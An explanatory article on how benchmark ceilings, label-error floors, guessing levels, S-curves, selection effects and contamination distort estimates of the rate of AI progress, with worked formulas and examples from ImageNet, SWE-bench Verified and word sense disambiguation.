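# Benchmark saturation and ceiling effects in measuring the rate of AI progress

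## How a rate of progress is read from test scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with reference answers and a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. If a benchmark stays in use for years, it can also measure the progress of the whole field. Researchers plot the best score at each date against time, and the slope of the line is a rate of progress. Many estimates of how fast AI is improving come from some version of this method. But every test has a maximum score, and the line flattens as systems approach it, even if the systems are still improving.

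Forecasters and AI companies act on these slopes. The research groups Epoch AI and METR track benchmark results and extrapolate them, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes. AI companies have written rates of progress into their safety rules, and *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the wordings. Anthropic's threshold involves a doubling of the rate of progress, plausibly caused by AI itself, OpenAI's involves a model generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and Google DeepMind's involves a substantial acceleration over historical rates. Regulators are involved indirectly, since laws such as the EU's AI Act and California's SB-53 increasingly require companies to have safety frameworks of this kind.

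### Scores and errors

Accuracy is the share of test items that a system gets right, and the error rate is the rest, so 91% accuracy means 9% error. "Right" here means that the answer matches the reference answer. (Some reference answers are themselves wrong, in ImageNet and MMLU among others, which matters a good deal later on.)

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs and the best-known test of image recognition. It contains over 14 million images in 20,000 categories, such as "strawberry" or "balloon", according to the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023*, part of Stanford HAI's yearly AI Index survey. The usual score is top-1 accuracy, which is how often the system's first guess matches the label. Top-5 accuracy is more lenient and counts an answer as correct if any of the first five guesses matches. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a set of about 16,000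 multiple-choice exam questions for language models, according to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). Each question has four options, so random answers score about 25%.

Speech recognition needs a different measure, because a transcript can go wrong in several places at once. The standard one is the word error rate:

WER = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words in the reference transcript

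Suppose the reference transcript reads "the last ferry leaves the harbour at half past nine", which is ten words, and the system writes "the last fairy leaves harbour at about half past nine". The scorer aligns the two so that the fewest corrections are needed. "Fairy" for "ferry" is a substitution, the missing second "the" is a deletion, and "about" is an insertion. Three errors on ten words give a word error rate (WER) of 30%. Because insertions count as errors but don't add to the length of the reference, a bad enough transcript can score above 100%, so WER is not strictly a proportion, though people often treat it as one. The two speech test sets that recur below are Switchboard, which contains recorded telephone conversations in English, and LibriSpeech, which contains recordings of people reading audiobooks.

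### From scores to a slope

Estimates of the rate of progress usually start from the highest score achieved by each date. Stanford HAI's *AI Index 2021 Report* (2021) notes that most measures of technical progress show how the best system at each point in time performs on a fixed benchmark. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) uses the term "frontier envelope" for the series of highest scores that any model has reached by each date. For each benchmark, the paper fits a straight line and two S-shaped curves to this series and keeps whichever fits best after a penalty for extra parameters.

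A record score can't fall, so a year in which nobody beats the old best shows up as a flat stretch, whatever the reason. The record also depends on which systems are eligible. In the Stanford HAI report for 2022, the best ImageNet accuracy is 91.0% if systems may train on extra data and 88.5% if they may not.

The simplest slope uses two scores. Anterola and colleagues propose a common alarm for all companies, triggered by a model that makes progress at least five times faster than trend over at least three months. They test it on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which scored 161 on an index that combines many benchmarks. An earlier Anthropic model had scored 145 about 134 days before, so the gain was about 43.6 index points a year. The baseline, from two older Anthropic models, was about 16.4 points a year. Progress therefore ran at roughly 2.7 times trend, too slow to trigger the alarm.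 They chose a combined index because a benchmark close to its maximum has no room left for an acceleration to appear.

### Four scales for the same progress

Points on an index, or percentage points on a single test, are the plainest unit. Three others are in common use.

The error's halving time is how long the error rate takes to fall by half. If the error falls from e₁ to e₂ over a period T, the halving time is T × ln 2 / ln(e₁/e₂), where ln is the natural logarithm.

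Log odds are the logarithm of the share right divided by the share wrong, ln(a / (1 − a)) for an accuracy a. An accuracy of 50% has log odds of zero. The scale has no top or bottom, and it stretches differences near 0% and 100%. A gain of 1.0 in log odds multiplies the ratio of right to wrong answers by about 2.7. Log odds are not always defined for speech scores, because word error rate (WER) can exceed 100%, so halving time is safer there.

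The last unit measures how much less computing power developers need each year to reach the same score.

Take a system whose accuracy rises from 80% to 90% to 95%, one year apart. The first three scales describe it like this (gains come from unrounded values):

| | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 90% | 95% |
| Gain in percentage points | | 10 | 5 |
| Error rate | 20% | 10% | 5% |
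| Halving time of the error | | 1 year | 1 year |
| Log odds | 1.39 | 2.20 | 2.94 |
| Gain in log odds | | 0.81 | 0.75 |

When accuracy rises from 80% to 90% in one year and to 95% in the next, progress halves in percentage points but is steady in halving time, because the error rate halves each year. In log odds, progress is nearly steady but slows slightly. Log odds equal ln(share right) minus ln(share wrong), so each halving of the error adds ln 2, or 0.69, and growth in the share right adds the rest. This second contribution shrinks toward zero as accuracy nears 100%, so halving time and log odds agree near the top of the scale. They differ more at lower accuracy, where cutting the error rate from 60% to 30% is also one halving but adds 1.25 in log odds.

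The choice matters even more for forecasts. A straight line fitted to the three accuracies predicts an impossible 103% for year 3. Steady halving of the error rate predicts 97.5%, and a straight line fitted to the log odds predicts 97.7%.

Researchers have long complained about measuring progress in percentage points. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, remark that going from 94.99% to 99.99% accuracy is much more impressive than going from 89% to 94%. Both are gains of five points, but the first cuts the error rate about 500-fold, while the second cuts it by slightly less than half. Nothing so far shows that each halving of the error rate takes the same amount of improvement in the system, so it would be premature to conclude that log odds or halving times are the true scale and that using percentage points is a mistake.

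Rates of progress calculated from the same real data can also look very different depending on the scale. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers rate language models' output on thousands of text-based job tasks. An output counted as a success if the worker judged it usable without edits. The researchers fitted a constant yearly gain in log odds for the best models released between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025. In that fit, the success rate rose by 7.9 to 10 percentage points a year, depending on how long the task takes a human. The failure rate halved every 2.2 to 2.8 years, and the length of task that a model could complete at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months.

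The last figure sounds much faster than the others, but they all describe the same fitted curve. Mertens and colleagues prefer the change in success rates, with good reason. In their data, success hardly depends on task length (making a task ten times as long lowers success by about 6.6 points), so a small general improvement greatly increases the length at which models reach, say, 60% success. If the curve were almost flat, the doubling time could be extremely short even though almost nothing had changed for the worker.

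The measured rate also depends on which systems are included in the fit. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) fitted log odds against time for GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark of PhD-level science questions. Seven record-setting models gave a slope of 1.0 a year. A broader sample of 53 results that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price gave 1.3, which fell to 0.68 when the cost of running the test was held constant. On this reading, about half of the progress measured in the broader sample accompanied higher spending per question. A forecast of what the best system will be able to do should probably include that half, but an estimate of how quickly the technology is becoming more efficient should exclude it.

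### Holding the score still

Measuring the computing power needed to reach a fixed score helps avoid ceiling effects because the score can be set well below the top of the test. Hernandez and Brown used 79.1% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, the level reached by AlexNet, the 2012 model that set off the modern wave of interest in neural networks. They retrained a series of later designs, mostly from public code, and counted the arithmetic operations each one needed to match AlexNet. By 2019, the number of operations required had fallen 44-fold. It had halved every 16 months, a fall of about 1.7-fold a year.

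The estimated savings in computing power depend heavily on which score one fixes. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, found that such estimates might vary about tenfold between an easy threshold and a hard one. Even old designs can reach an easy threshold with a bit more computing power, so newer designs seem to save little. If the threshold is hard, an old design might need an almost unlimited amount, and the savings look enormous. Erdil and Besiroglu instead modelled ImageNet accuracy in log odds, as a function of computing power, training data and year. They estimated that the computing power needed for a given accuracy halved every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval from 4 to 25 months.

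Estimates for language models are no more precise. Ho and colleagues estimate that the training computation needed for a fixed capability falls about sixfold a year, but their range runs from no fall to 50-fold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives two- to sixfold, citing a study from 2024. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that many measured gains depend on the scale of computation and on the older design chosen for comparison, which would make a single yearly figure misleading. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year for the models offering the best value. Measuring at a fixed score keeps the test's ceiling from distorting these rates, but the results vary widely.

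### ImageNet in 2022

The AI Index compares the best result on each benchmark with the previous year's best. In Stanford HAI's interview *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation* (2023), Vanessa Parli of the Index's steering committee said that the best ImageNet system of 2021 was 91% accurate and that accuracy improved by only 0.1 percentage points in 2022. The full Stanford HAI report dates the 91.0% to 2022, a discrepancy too small to matter here, and puts it 27.7 points above the level a decade earlier.

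Most of this slowdown remains when progress is measured on other scales, unlike the one in the 80–90–95 example, which was an illusion of the percentage scale. Over the decade the error fell from 36.7% to 9.0%, halving about every five years. At the pace of 2022, when it fell from 9.1% to 9.0%, the next halving would take around 60 years. The yearly gain in log odds dropped from about 0.18 on average to about 0.01. The slowdown is roughly 28-fold in percentage points and 13- to 15-fold on the other two scales.

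Progress in image recognition may have slowed, or the test may have run out of room to show it. Parli took the second view, saying "there just isn't really any improvement to be made." Some evidence supports this. The Index team looked at some 50 benchmarks that year, saw minimal progress on most of them, and left some out of the report for that reason. The Stanford HAI report for 2021 had already noted flattening on some of the largest vision benchmarks and called for harder ones, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2024* (2024) listed ImageNet as saturated. AI in general was also still advancing. Google's large language model PaLM and ChatGPT both came out in 2022, although advances with text are weak evidence about image recognition.

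At 91%, nine images in every hundred still counted as errors, so anyone claiming that the test had no room left to show progress needs to explain why a better system couldn't have classified most of those images correctly. Image classifiers may also have stopped getting much better, or the strongest groups may have moved on to other problems, leaving few people trying for the record. The plotted line would look the same in each case. To distinguish between these explanations, one needs to know what a perfect system would have scored.

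## Ceilings, floors, saturation and stagnation

People use the word "ceiling" for several different limits on benchmark scores, and a benchmark can reach one of them while it is still far from the others. The simplest is the arithmetic maximum, such as 100% accuracy or zero errors in a transcript. On most tests, scores reach another limit first. For example, some ImageNet labels are wrong, so a system that recognised every photograph correctly would still score below 100%.

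### Limits set by the answer key

The score ceiling is the highest score a perfect system could get. If 4% of a test's reference answers are wrong, a system that always gives the true answer is marked wrong on those items and scores 96%. The error floor is the corresponding lowest error rate, here 4%.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects, with automatic tests that check whether a system's code is right. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's models had failed to solve consistently. Engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of them (about 82 problems), such as tests that require a function name missing from the problem description. If correct code failed on all 82 and the remaining problems were sound, the ceiling would be about 84%, and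 the best systems had already reached 80.9%. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* earlier estimated that 5–10% of the problems were faulty, which would put the ceiling at 90–95%.

A system that has memorised the answer key can score above this kind of ceiling, which is the score a system would get by being right. OpenAI noticed that its model GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that wasn't in the description, and the model supplied it after recalling which later version of the software had introduced it. Contamination, the presence of test items or their answers in a system's training data, can therefore raise a score above the ceiling, so a record of 90% wouldn't prove that the ceiling is higher than 84%.

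Ambiguous items also lower the ceiling, and correcting the answer key doesn't fix them. Suppose one question in ten has two defensible answers, and the test's writers chose the more popular one three times out of four. Even a perfect system can't reliably predict which answer they chose on a given question, so it scores highest by always giving the more popular one. Its expected score is then 97.5%.

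Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, expresses the limit in terms of information. Let X be the question as the system receives it and Y the reference answer. H(Y) is the uncertainty about the answer before anyone reads the question, and I(X;Y) is the part of that uncertainty which the question removes. Then

reliability ceiling = I(X;Y) / H(Y)

No model of any size can exceed this value, because a model's only input is X, and processing X can't add information about Y. In the example, with four answer options that are equally common overall, H(Y) is 2 bits and the question leaves about 0.08 bits unresolved on average, so the reliability ceiling is about 0.96. This differs from the 97.5% above because it is the share of uncertainty resolved, not the share of right answers.

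Majumdar divides what is missing into a resolvable gap and a subjective gap. More context closes the resolvable gap. For example, "Who is the prime minister?" has one answer once the country and date are known. The subjective gap remains no matter what the system learns, because the right answer depends on taste, as when judges grade short stories. The ceiling also depends on the scoring rule. Many different programs solve the same coding problem, so a test that demanded one exact text would have a low ceiling, while a test that accepts any working program can have a ceiling of 100%.

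### Guessing and human performance

The guessing level, at the other end of the scale, is the score that random answers get. On MMLU it is 25%, so a system that knows a fifth of the answers and guesses the rest scores 40%. Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, point out that the level depends on the dataset. It is 50% if there are two equally common classes, but differs if one is more common. (If 90% of a test's X-rays show healthy lungs, answering "healthy" every time scores 90%.) A system can score below the guessing level if misleading questions lead it to wrong answers or if it gives its answers in the wrong format.

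Human performance is a useful comparison, but it isn't a limit. If people average 85% on a test of 1,000 questions and two systems score 90% and 94%, the test can still rank the systems, because the gap between them is more than three times its standard error (the typical error from using only a sample of questions). *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) leaves human performance out of its definition of saturation partly for this reason, and partly because human baselines are often missing or inconsistently measured. People also make mistakes, for example when transcribing speech, so their score may be well below the ceiling. Beating the human score may also mean little, since Ott and colleagues note that language models that did so often exploited quirks of the test that didn't carry over to other data.

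### When a test stops ranking the best systems

Whether a test can separate two systems depends on the number of items as well as on the scores. For a score s on n independent items, each marked right or wrong, the standard error is √(s(1 − s)/n). *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calculates a standard error of 4 percentage points at 50% accuracy on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. If one system scores 50% and another 55%, the standard error of the difference is about 5.5 points, so the test can't reliably rank them, even though both scores are far below the ceiling.

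Better statistics recover some of the lost precision. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing two systems question by question. The same questions tend to be hard for both, so this cancels much of the noise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* finds that controlled experiments can detect differences several times smaller if researchers also average over repeated answers.

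Adding items to a benchmark helps distinguish the best systems only if the items are suitably difficult. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) presents a model in which an item separates the best systems most sharply when its difficulty matches their ability. These systems all get far easier items right and far harder items wrong, so they can become indistinguishable when their scores are near the bottom of a test's range as well as near the top.

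Akhtar and colleagues build their definitions on this. A benchmark is saturated if the top systems are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are close to the benchmark's ceiling. If the top systems are indistinguishable but still far from the ceiling, the benchmark is stagnant. The difference matters for forecasts because stagnation can end, as it did on ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract visual puzzles. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, scores rose only from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024. Then OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. Later models have passed 90%.

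Ott and colleagues had earlier collected results for 3,765 vision and language benchmarks and used an algorithm to group the record curves by shape. Of 1,079 curves, 460 looked like continuous growth, 378 rose early and then levelled off, and 241 stayed flat for a while and then jumped. They recognise that a long halt can have any of the causes that might explain ImageNet's slowdown, but their method can't tell these causes apart, and they label the group of 378 "saturation/stagnation".

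Nobody had worked out the ceiling for most benchmarks, so Ott and colleagues measured each gain as a share of the distance between the first and last records. Every curve therefore ends at 100% of its own range. Their source also included only about a third of published record results, so some of the flat stretches may be gaps in the data. ImageNet is their example of continuous growth, although its record barely rose that year.

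### The saturation index

Akhtar and colleagues replace the shape of the curve with a number that anyone can calculate from a single leaderboard. Let s₁ be the best score and s₅ the fifth best. The index is

S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

and SE is the standard error of the gap:

SE = √( (s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / n^0.5 )

S is 1 if the first and fifth systems tie, and it falls toward 0 as the gap between them grows relative to the noise. The paper classes values of 0.7 or more as high and values of 0.9 or more as very high. Unusually, the formula divides by the square root of the number of items n, where textbook formulas divide by n itself, so a test with 400 items counts as if it had 20.

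If the best score on such a test is 95% and the fifth-best is 93%, the standard error is √((0.0475 + 0.0651)/20), or 0.075. R is then 0.02/0.075, about 0.27, and S is about 0.93, which is very high. With the full 400 items, the standard error would be 0.017, R would be 1.19 and S would be 0.24, which counts as low. But a gap of 1.19 standard errors is still below the 1.96 needed to count as real by the usual 95% criterion, so a benchmark can have a low S even when its top systems can't be reliably ranked.

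Akhtar and colleagues chose the square root of n because their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand. With the full n, the largest tests would have tiny standard errors and would hardly ever look saturated. Their reason is practical, but there are also statistical reasons for some discount, since questions that come in groups carry less information than independent ones. Miller gives the example of DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, where allowing for the grouping makes the standard error about three times as large. The test is then equivalent to roughly 1,030 independent questions, whereas the square-root rule would count it as 98.

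Comparing systems question by question would move the index in the opposite direction. In the 400-item example, if the two systems' right and wrong answers had a correlation of 0.5, Miller's paired formula would give an S of about 0.06. Leaderboards usually publish only total scores, so the index can't use question-level comparisons.

A generous allowance for noise still has some merit, because luck alone will separate the best and worst of five scores even when all five systems are equally good. If the noise were independent and the formula used the full n, five such systems would typically produce an R of about 1.6 and an S of about 0.07, and the benchmark would look unsaturated.

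### Sixty benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 text benchmarks for language models, drawn mainly from the reports that large AI developers publish with their models. S was at least 0.7 for 29 of them and at least 0.9 for 14.

Akhtar and colleagues then looked for properties associated with high values of S. Older benchmarks tend to have higher values. S is at least 0.7 for 42.9% of benchmarks from the past 24 months and 54.5% of those more than 60 months old, but this raw trend isn't statistically significant. They put more weight on a regression that considers many properties together, in which age and test size have the most consistent effects. They attribute the effect of age to developers optimising against the same fixed target until the scores bunch together, though they say that their data can't establish the cause.

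Larger tests have lower values of S, partly because of the formula itself. If the scores stay the same, R grows with the fourth root of n, so a test with 100 times as many items has an R about three times as large. Larger tests do measure more precisely, but their lower S is weak evidence that they stay useful for longer in any other sense.

Many benchmark designers keep their questions secret to make their benchmarks last, so the result on private test data has attracted attention. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference between public and private benchmarks, but only four of the 60 were private, and a sample that small could miss even a fairly large benefit. It is safer to conclude that the study failed to find a protective effect than that secrecy doesn't work.

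Expert curation looks more promising. Benchmarks that experts wrote or selected were less saturated than others of comparable age. The evidence is still thin, because crowdsourced benchmarks are older on average and the only clearly significant difference in this comparison is in age (p = 0.0017), not saturation. Benchmarks built from templates didn't differ significantly in saturation from the rest (p = 0.10), and citation counts had no significant effect after adjusting for age (p = 0.12). Multilingual benchmarks seemed less saturated than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average.

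### A hard limit or a pause

The count of 29 depends heavily on the settings. The table lists five benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues work through, and the last column shows the result of their formula with the full number of items.

| Benchmark | Items | Gap between first and fifth (points) | S | S with full n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Math-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
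| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | below 0.01 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | below 0.01 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | below 0.01 |

Akhtar and colleagues sort values of S into five categories, from very low to very high, and report how many benchmarks stay in the same category when the settings change. 48% do if the index compares the first system with the third instead of the fifth, 23% do if it ignores test size, and only 18% do if it uses the full n. They say most of the moves are to a neighbouring category, but three of the five benchmarks in the table move further. The ranking of benchmarks changes much less, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.92 between settings. The index is therefore a reasonable way to tell which of two benchmarks separates the top systems less well, but it is much less reliable as evidence that nearly half of all benchmarks are saturated.

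By definition, saturation requires scores close to the ceiling, but Akhtar and colleagues rarely know the ceiling and use the best observed score in its place. This puts the best system at the ceiling however badly it does, so the requirement excludes nothing. LiveBench, a general test whose makers regularly replace the questions, has the highest S in the table even though its top scores are only about 79%. The best system on Math-500, a set of mathematics problems, scores 99.2%. Akhtar and colleagues describe LiveBench as probably stagnant, and they acknowledge that saturation and stagnation are hard to separate without good estimates of noise and ceilings. The 29 benchmarks with high values therefore include both saturated and stagnant ones.

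Majumdar uses the same index to look for limits set by ambiguity. Mathematics benchmarks with high S all have nearly perfect top scores, while most writing benchmarks have high S and top scores well below the maximum. Natural Questions and QuAC, two older question-answering sets, also combine high S with top scores well short of perfect. Ambiguity could explain these low scores, but so could errors in the answer keys, or the strongest groups may have stopped submitting results to old benchmarks. ARC-AGI-1 would also have shown a similar cluster of low scores in early 2024.

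Systems with the same score can still differ in ability. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tests this by simulating saturation. The researchers took items that the three best models of one half-year had all solved, and kept only correct solutions, so that every model had a perfect score. A language model then compared the solutions in pairs, and the researchers used its judgements to predict how able newer models would be on harder items. Across 16 models, the prediction error was about a fifth of the error from assuming that each new model was as able as the average older one. That baseline is easy to beat when models are improving, but the information behind the predictions came entirely from answers with identical marks.

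The method isn't reliable enough to correct a trend. In mathematics and science, it failed to beat the simple assumption in four of ten half-year periods, and judgements calibrated on models from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models, which appeared in early 2025. A sudden change like this in how models work is when forecasters would most want to know whether models are still improving despite a flat trend line.

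## How a floor or ceiling bends a fitted trend

Suppose a fraction f of a benchmark's reference answers is wrong, and a right answer on one of those items counts as an error. Let e be the system's true error rate, and suppose its mistakes fall equally often on items with right and wrong reference answers. Every item with a wrong reference answer then counts against the system. On the rest it loses only what it really gets wrong:

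observed error = f + (1 − f)e

The formula leaves out the chance that a system's mistake matches the wrong reference answer. When e reaches zero, the observed error is still f, the error floor.

A floor that stays the same from year to year still distorts a trend in halving times, because those depend on ratios. With f constant, the rate at which the logarithm of the error falls is

observed rate = true rate × (1 − f)e / (f + (1 − f)e)

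The fraction on the right is the share of observed errors that come from items with sound reference answers. It is near 1 when e is much larger than f and shrinks toward zero as e falls. It also equals 1 − f/(observed error), so the trend shows 90% of the true speed when the observed error is ten times the floor, and half when it is twice the floor.

Take f = 3% and a true error that halves every period:

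| Period | True error | Observed error | Apparent halving time since the period before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24% | 26.3% | |
| 1 | 12% | 14.6% | 1.2 periods |
| 2 | 6% | 8.8% | 1.4 periods |
| 3 | 3% | 5.9% | 1.7 periods |
| 4 | 1.5% | 4.5% | 2.5 periods |

The true error falls 16-fold, but the observed error falls only about sixfold. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the observed errors gives a halving time of 1.6 periods, and this estimate depends on which periods are included. Using log odds doesn't remove the distortion, since the observed gain per period shrinks from 0.73 to 0.30 while the true gain shrinks from 0.84 to 0.71. In percentage points, the floor reduces each gain by only 3%, but gains on that scale shrink even when the error keeps halving, as the 80–90–95 example showed.

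The five numbers in the third column don't reveal the floor, because a system whose progress really slowed could produce exactly the same numbers against a perfect answer key. Estimates of f have to come from outside the trend, usually from people checking reference answers, and they tend to be too low. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) calls its own figures a loose lower bound, because reviewers looked only at items that an algorithm had flagged.

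Small differences in f can matter a great deal. The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI asked whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the dataset. Taken at face value, these scores imply that the error halves every 15 months. If 5% of the problems fail correct code, the halving time is 12 months, and if 10% do, it is 8. With the 16% that OpenAI's audit would allow at most, it is under 4 months. (Contamination makes all of these figures doubtful for this particular test.)

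### When systems share the answer key's mistakes

The formula depends on the system's errors being independent of the errors in the answer key. Lam and Stork (2003), in *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels*, started by assuming the same independence and a known rate of mislabelling. They also derived upper and lower bounds on the true error for when the errors are not independent.

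Such bounds can be wide. If the observed error is 4.5% and 3% of the reference answers are wrong, the true error can be anywhere from 1.5% to 7.5%. It is 1.5% if the system answers every mislabelled item correctly and loses credit for each one. It is 7.5% if the system gives the answer key's wrong answer on every mislabelled item, gets credit for each, and also gets another 4.5% of all items wrong.

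Dependence can also change the shape of the bend, because wrong reference answers may sit mostly on hard items, which systems would fail anyway. In the extreme case, the observed error equals the true error until it reaches the floor, and then stops falling. The series in the table would be 24, 12, 6, 3 and 3%. A forecaster would see the error halve steadily until progress seemed to stop, so a straight line so far doesn't prove that the floor is distant.

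Word sense disambiguation provides a direct test of this. The task is to decide which dictionary sense a word has in a sentence, such as whether "bank" means a riverside or an institution. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) scored each system's answers to the same 4,861 items against three answer keys: the original, a corrected version from 2022, and the paper's own further correction. The answers stayed the same, so any difference between a system's three scores comes from the key.

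| System | Error, original key | Error, 2022 key | Error, 2026 key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.8% | 19.0% | 17.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 14.6% | 8.2% | 4.4% |
| ConSeC | 18.2% | 15.8% | 15.1% |
| SANDWiCH | 13.4% | 13.9% | 14.8% |

Between GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.5, the error falls by a factor of 1.6 on the original key, 2.3 on the 2022 key and 3.9 on the newest. The error therefore halves less than once on the original key and almost twice on the newest, which is the bias the formula predicts.

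The independence assumption fails badly, though. If it held, every system's scores would imply roughly the same f for the original key. Taking the 2026 key as the truth, GPT-5.5's scores imply about 11%, GPT-4o-mini's 8%, and those of ConSeC, a specialised system from 2021, only 4%. SANDWiCH, another specialised system, scores worse as the key improves, which can't happen under independence unless a system is wrong about half the time or more. It must share many of the original key's mistakes. SANDWiCH beats GPT-5.5 on the original key but makes more than three times as many errors on the newest one, so anyone comparing the two on the original key would get the direction of progress wrong as well as its speed.

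The newest answer key may be biased toward language models' preferences. Reviewers checked only items on which at least six of eight GPT-5.5 variants disagreed with the 2022 answer, so corrections could only move toward readings that some strong language model preferred. Claude Fable 5, which came out after that selection, still gained 3.3 points from the last correction, compared with 3.8 for GPT-5.5. This makes a bias toward GPT-5.5 alone unlikely, but language models may share preferences. The 2.3-fold figure is safer because the 2022 key predates both GPT models.

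Systems trained on flawed labels don't always reproduce the flaws. In *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth*, Cormack and Kołcz report that labels from users' feedback were wrong more often than the best spam filters, including filters trained on labels from the same source. Scattered mistakes probably average out in training, but a system can learn annotators' consistent habits. The floor formula suits scattered mistakes much better than consistent ones.

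### Guessing and the steep middle

At the bottom of the scale, the guessing level hides early progress. If a system knows a share k of the answers on a four-option test and guesses the rest, its expected score is 25% + 75% × k. If k doubles each period, from 1% to 2%, 4% and 8%, the expected scores are 25.8, 26.5, 28 and 31%. On a test with 500 questions, the standard error is about 1.9 points, so the first two doublings are too small to detect, and progress appears to begin only when the score climbs away from 25%.

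The size of this distortion depends on the scale. In log odds, k gains 2.15 over those three periods, while the score gains only 0.26. Guessing doesn't change the error's halving time, because it multiplies every error rate by the same 0.75, but a floor on the error rate does.

Even without guessing, scores usually follow an S-curve. Ho and colleagues model a benchmark score as nearly flat while the test is too hard, roughly linear in the middle and flat again once it is too easy. With their logistic curve and a capability that rises by one unit each period, the score can run 5, 12, 27, 50, 73, 88 and 95%, with gains of about 7, 15, 23, 23, 15 and 7 points. The curve is more than five times as steep at 50% as at 5%. An alarm set at five times the usual speed, like the one Anterola and colleagues propose, would go off if it were applied to percentage-point gains on a single benchmark of this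 kind, even though capability grew steadily.

Progress therefore seems to speed up as scores enter the middle of the curve and slow down as they leave it. For a sense of scale, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that scores on SWE-Bench Pro, a successor to SWE-bench Verified, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. That is about seven points a month, compared with one point a month on the older test.

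If the curve is logistic, converting scores to log odds should remove the effect of position on the curve, but scores still rise by 3.9 log-odds units a year on the newer test and 0.7 on the older one. The curve's steep middle explains only a small part of this gap. A floor could explain much more. If the older test had a ceiling of 84%, its rate would be about 2.5 a year instead of 0.7.

### Choosing the tests and choosing the winner

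Researchers tend to adopt a benchmark when systems start to make progress on it and drop it when scores cluster near the top. This selects the steep part of each curve, so the average slope across the benchmarks in use at any time will overstate the pace of progress. In the S-curve above, someone who follows the test only from 12% to 88% sees an average gain of 19 points per period. Following it from below 1% to above 99% would give about 10, even though capability grows at the same rate throughout.

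Reporting can unintentionally have the same effect. The AI Index's 2023 report omitted some nearly flat benchmarks, so a reader who averaged the slopes in it would get too high a figure. Someone who keeps plotting only the old tests would get too low a figure.

Noise tends to push the best score on a benchmark above the true accuracy of the system that earned it. Suppose ten equally good systems each have a true accuracy of 90% on a test of 500 questions. The standard error of each score is 1.3 points, and if the noise is independent, the best of the ten will score about 92% on average. With fifty such systems, the best will score about 93%, so the record rises by a point just because more systems were tested. In practice the gain is smaller, since systems tend to find the same questions hard, and that shared part of the noise doesn't raise one system's score above the others.

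A lucky record also makes progress look too fast when it is set, and then hides real improvements until a system is good or lucky enough to beat it. The word-sense leaderboard of Philippov and colleagues covers 57 models and 192 runs, and shows the best run for each model family. GPT-5.5 leads with 95.6%. Its margin over Claude Fable 5 is 0.39 points (95% confidence interval −0.14 to 0.95), so the record may owe something to luck.

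### Contamination

Most distortions near the top of a test make progress look slower, but contamination makes it look faster. Concern about contamination in language models goes back at least to 2020, when Brown and colleagues searched for word sequences shared by test sets and training data, as *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (2025) recounts.

*DCR* (2025) distinguishes exposure to test items alone from exposure to items together with their labels. Seeing only the questions may make them familiar, but it can't teach a system which wrong answer the key contains. Seeing the labels can. If a system has memorised the reference answers to a share c of the items, right or wrong, its observed error becomes

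(1 − c) × (f + (1 − f)e)

In the final period of the worked series, with f = 3% and e = 1.5%, memorising half the test would cut the observed error from 4.5% to 2.2%, which is below the floor. If all the memorising happened in that period, the apparent halving time would be 0.7 periods instead of 2.5, faster than the true pace. An error rate below a well-measured floor is therefore a warning sign of memorisation.

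A constant amount of contamination would raise every score without changing the halving time, but there are reasons to expect the amount to grow. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey, describes a machine translation experiment in which larger models were more sensitive to contamination than smaller ones. If record-setting models get bigger over the years, contamination increasingly inflates their scores, which steepens the trend. The survey also reports that altered copies of test items, with words masked or noise added, can raise scores almost as much as clean data of the same kind, so deleting exact copies from the training data is only a partial defence.

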